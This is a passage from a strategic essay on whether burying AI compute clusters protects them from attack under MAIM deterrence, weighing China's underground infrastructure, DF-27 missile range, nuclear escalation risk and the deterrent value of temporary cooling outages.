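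China also has far more experience of building underground than the owners of today's data centres. It has thousands of underground military facilities and adds more every year, according to a 2024 Pentagon report summarised in The Week's *Inside China's expanding underground bunkers, nuclear arsenal* (2024). An earlier Pentagon report, quoted by The Washington Times (2023), says that precision bombing in other countries' wars convinced China it needed deeper shelters. American officials attributed much the same motive to Iraq's imitators in 1997. China has since built tunnels, railways, factories, and air and naval bases underground, as redundant "nodes" that can take over from one another. The Washington Times (2024) reports that its nuclear command bunkers, known as "dragon lairs", are growing in number and scale.

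According to Asia Times, the nuclear policy scholar James Acton says some of China's leadership command posts are as deep as 700 metres and thinks they would be hard to destroy even with nuclear penetrators. That fits the National Research Council's estimates, but it is weak evidence about how well depth would protect AI compute. A command post needs only modest cooling, while a gigawatt cluster would have to bring as much heat to the surface from 700 metres as from 100.

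In a more relevant proposal, published in February 2026, Zhang Shishu of the Chinese state-owned builder PowerChina suggested burying strategic energy facilities across western China, including hydropower hubs in the south-west. The reported plan does not mention data centres, and it is an expert's suggestion, not a government decision. But a large river, a mountain and a hydroelectric plant would together meet most of the physical needs of a buried cluster, and western China is far from any American base. China would have the sites and the tunnelling crews to bury AI computers at scale if it chose to.

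In the other direction, China now has a conventional missile, the DF-27, with a maximum range of 8,000 kilometres, which covers Alaska, Hawaii and parts of the continental United States (Erickson 2025, *China's DF-27 Conventional ICBM & ASBM*). Erickson calls China the first country publicly known to have fielded a conventionally armed intercontinental missile. All the other Chinese conventional strike weapons on the Pentagon's list, including the bombers, have a reach of 5,500 kilometres or less. Submarines and saboteurs could get closer, but China has nothing like the fleet of aircraft that circled over Iran.

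The DF-27 gives China some ability to shut down a buried American cluster within its range, because a missile can wreck a cooling plant without penetrating rock. China is much less able to keep the cluster shut, because each repeat strike means launching more long-range missiles at a nuclear power. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute, conclude that being on home soil protects most American and Chinese data centres from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks. They still expect that planners will have to defend the largest campuses against sabotage, cyberattack and conventional strikes.

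Each round of missiles would also carry a risk of nuclear war. China's Rocket Force deliberately mixes its conventional and nuclear weapons, bases and command networks, and The Washington Times (2026) quotes a warning that the other side won't know whether a warhead is nuclear "until impact". China is building a system to launch its nuclear missiles before incoming ones land. The Pentagon says Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. The Pentagon also thinks China increasingly wants its nuclear forces to deter conventional attacks, despite its promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

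An American strike on a mountain in the Chinese interior might look like an attack on China's nuclear forces. Asia Times cites modelling by Ryan Snyder in which a single accurate conventional cruise missile could have a better than 90 percent chance of destroying a missile silo. If Chinese commanders believe something similar, they can't rule out that conventional missiles flying west threaten their nuclear deterrent.

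The risk of nuclear use grows with the number of strikes. If each strike had an independent 1 percent chance of leading to nuclear use (an invented figure), thirteen strikes would carry a total risk of about 12 percent. In a real war the chances would not be independent, and the first strike might be the most dangerous because nobody would know what was coming next. But a long campaign gives both governments many more chances to make a mistake than a single raid does. Between nuclear powers, the added risk from needing thirteen strikes instead of one may matter more than the cost of the extra weapons.

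The limit on repeat strikes applies mainly to distant nuclear powers. Ukraine does not control the air over Russia, yet its drones hit several Russian data centres within weeks, and Iran's drones have only a short flight to the Emirates. A neighbour with plenty of cheap drones can strike a cooling plant repeatedly, much as Brookings fears. Burial therefore protects a cluster's output less well against a neighbour than against an enemy across an ocean. It still protects the chips, which is probably what Russia cares about most.

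### An outage as a threat

MAIM depends on threats, so functional defeat may matter even if nobody carries it out. A threat only to switch off a rival's cluster might deter better than a threat to destroy it, because it is more believable. It might also deter less well, because the rival could tolerate a shutdown.

A government might measure a threat by its expected delay, which is the delay the attack would cause multiplied by the chance that it happens. With the illustrative figures, a certain six-week outage has the same expected delay as a 78-week loss with a probability of about 8 percent. If American leaders thought there was less than an 8 percent chance of China destroying a large cluster on American soil, then by this measure they would be more concerned about a threat to its cooling that they fully expected China to carry out.

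A six-week outage can matter a great deal in a close race. Two would use up almost all of a three-month lead, but very little of a two-year lead. A functional strike is also more useful late in a race than early, when the victim has plenty of time to catch up. The attacker therefore needs better intelligence, because interrupting an ordinary training run achieves little, and the owner learns which repairs to prepare for.

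Reversible damage also gives the attacker something to offer, because a government whose chips are idle but intact can get them working again by agreeing to stop. If the chips have burned, giving in won't bring them back, and the government may decide to rebuild and retaliate. Delaney argues, about escalation in general, that starting with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage shows a rival where the limits are and leaves time to negotiate before an all-out war.

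China's military seems to see value in attacks of this kind. The Pentagon says that China has a large stock of reversible weapons against satellites, including jammers and lasers, and probably thinks the flexibility of lasers helps it control escalation. It also says that China could use a cyberattack to disrupt a target such as an American gas pipeline for days to weeks, probably to deter the United States from joining a war by demonstrating what China can do. These American judgements about Chinese intentions show that planners take temporary outages seriously, but they don't show that such threats work.

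The objection that an outage is too weak to deter is hard to answer when the prize is superintelligence. By the earlier calculation, a government that valued winning highly enough would keep racing even if its computers would probably not survive sabotage. Burial would make survival likely, and a threat to interrupt the work for six weeks does little to change the government's decision. Delaney counts sabotage as successful only if it delays American AI development by at least six months. That would take five consecutive six-week outages at every site that could continue the work. Even without requiring burial to fail, he puts the chance of such a delay from MAIM at only about 25 percent, the product of probabilities of 70, 60 and 60 percent.

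The means of attack may also cancel the advantage of reversibility. Ballistic missiles landing on a cooling plant in Nevada or Sichuan would kill people and might look like the start of a nuclear war, and the victim would take little comfort from the chips being undamaged. Cyberattacks and covert sabotage would be less deadly and less likely to escalate, so a government would find them easier to bear and would more readily believe a threat to use them. But backup pumps, stored water and quick repairs also work best against these methods.

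Burial alone would still leave a rival options other than missiles, because hackers could attack the cluster's networks and a small drone could reach its cooling plant. It would therefore not create the danger that *Against racing to AGI* warns of, in which missiles are the only option left. A buried cluster that could also run sealed for months, with its own power and no outside network, would leave a rival few options short of major war. Based on the heat calculations, only small clusters could run this way, not the gigawatt sites that worry rivals most.
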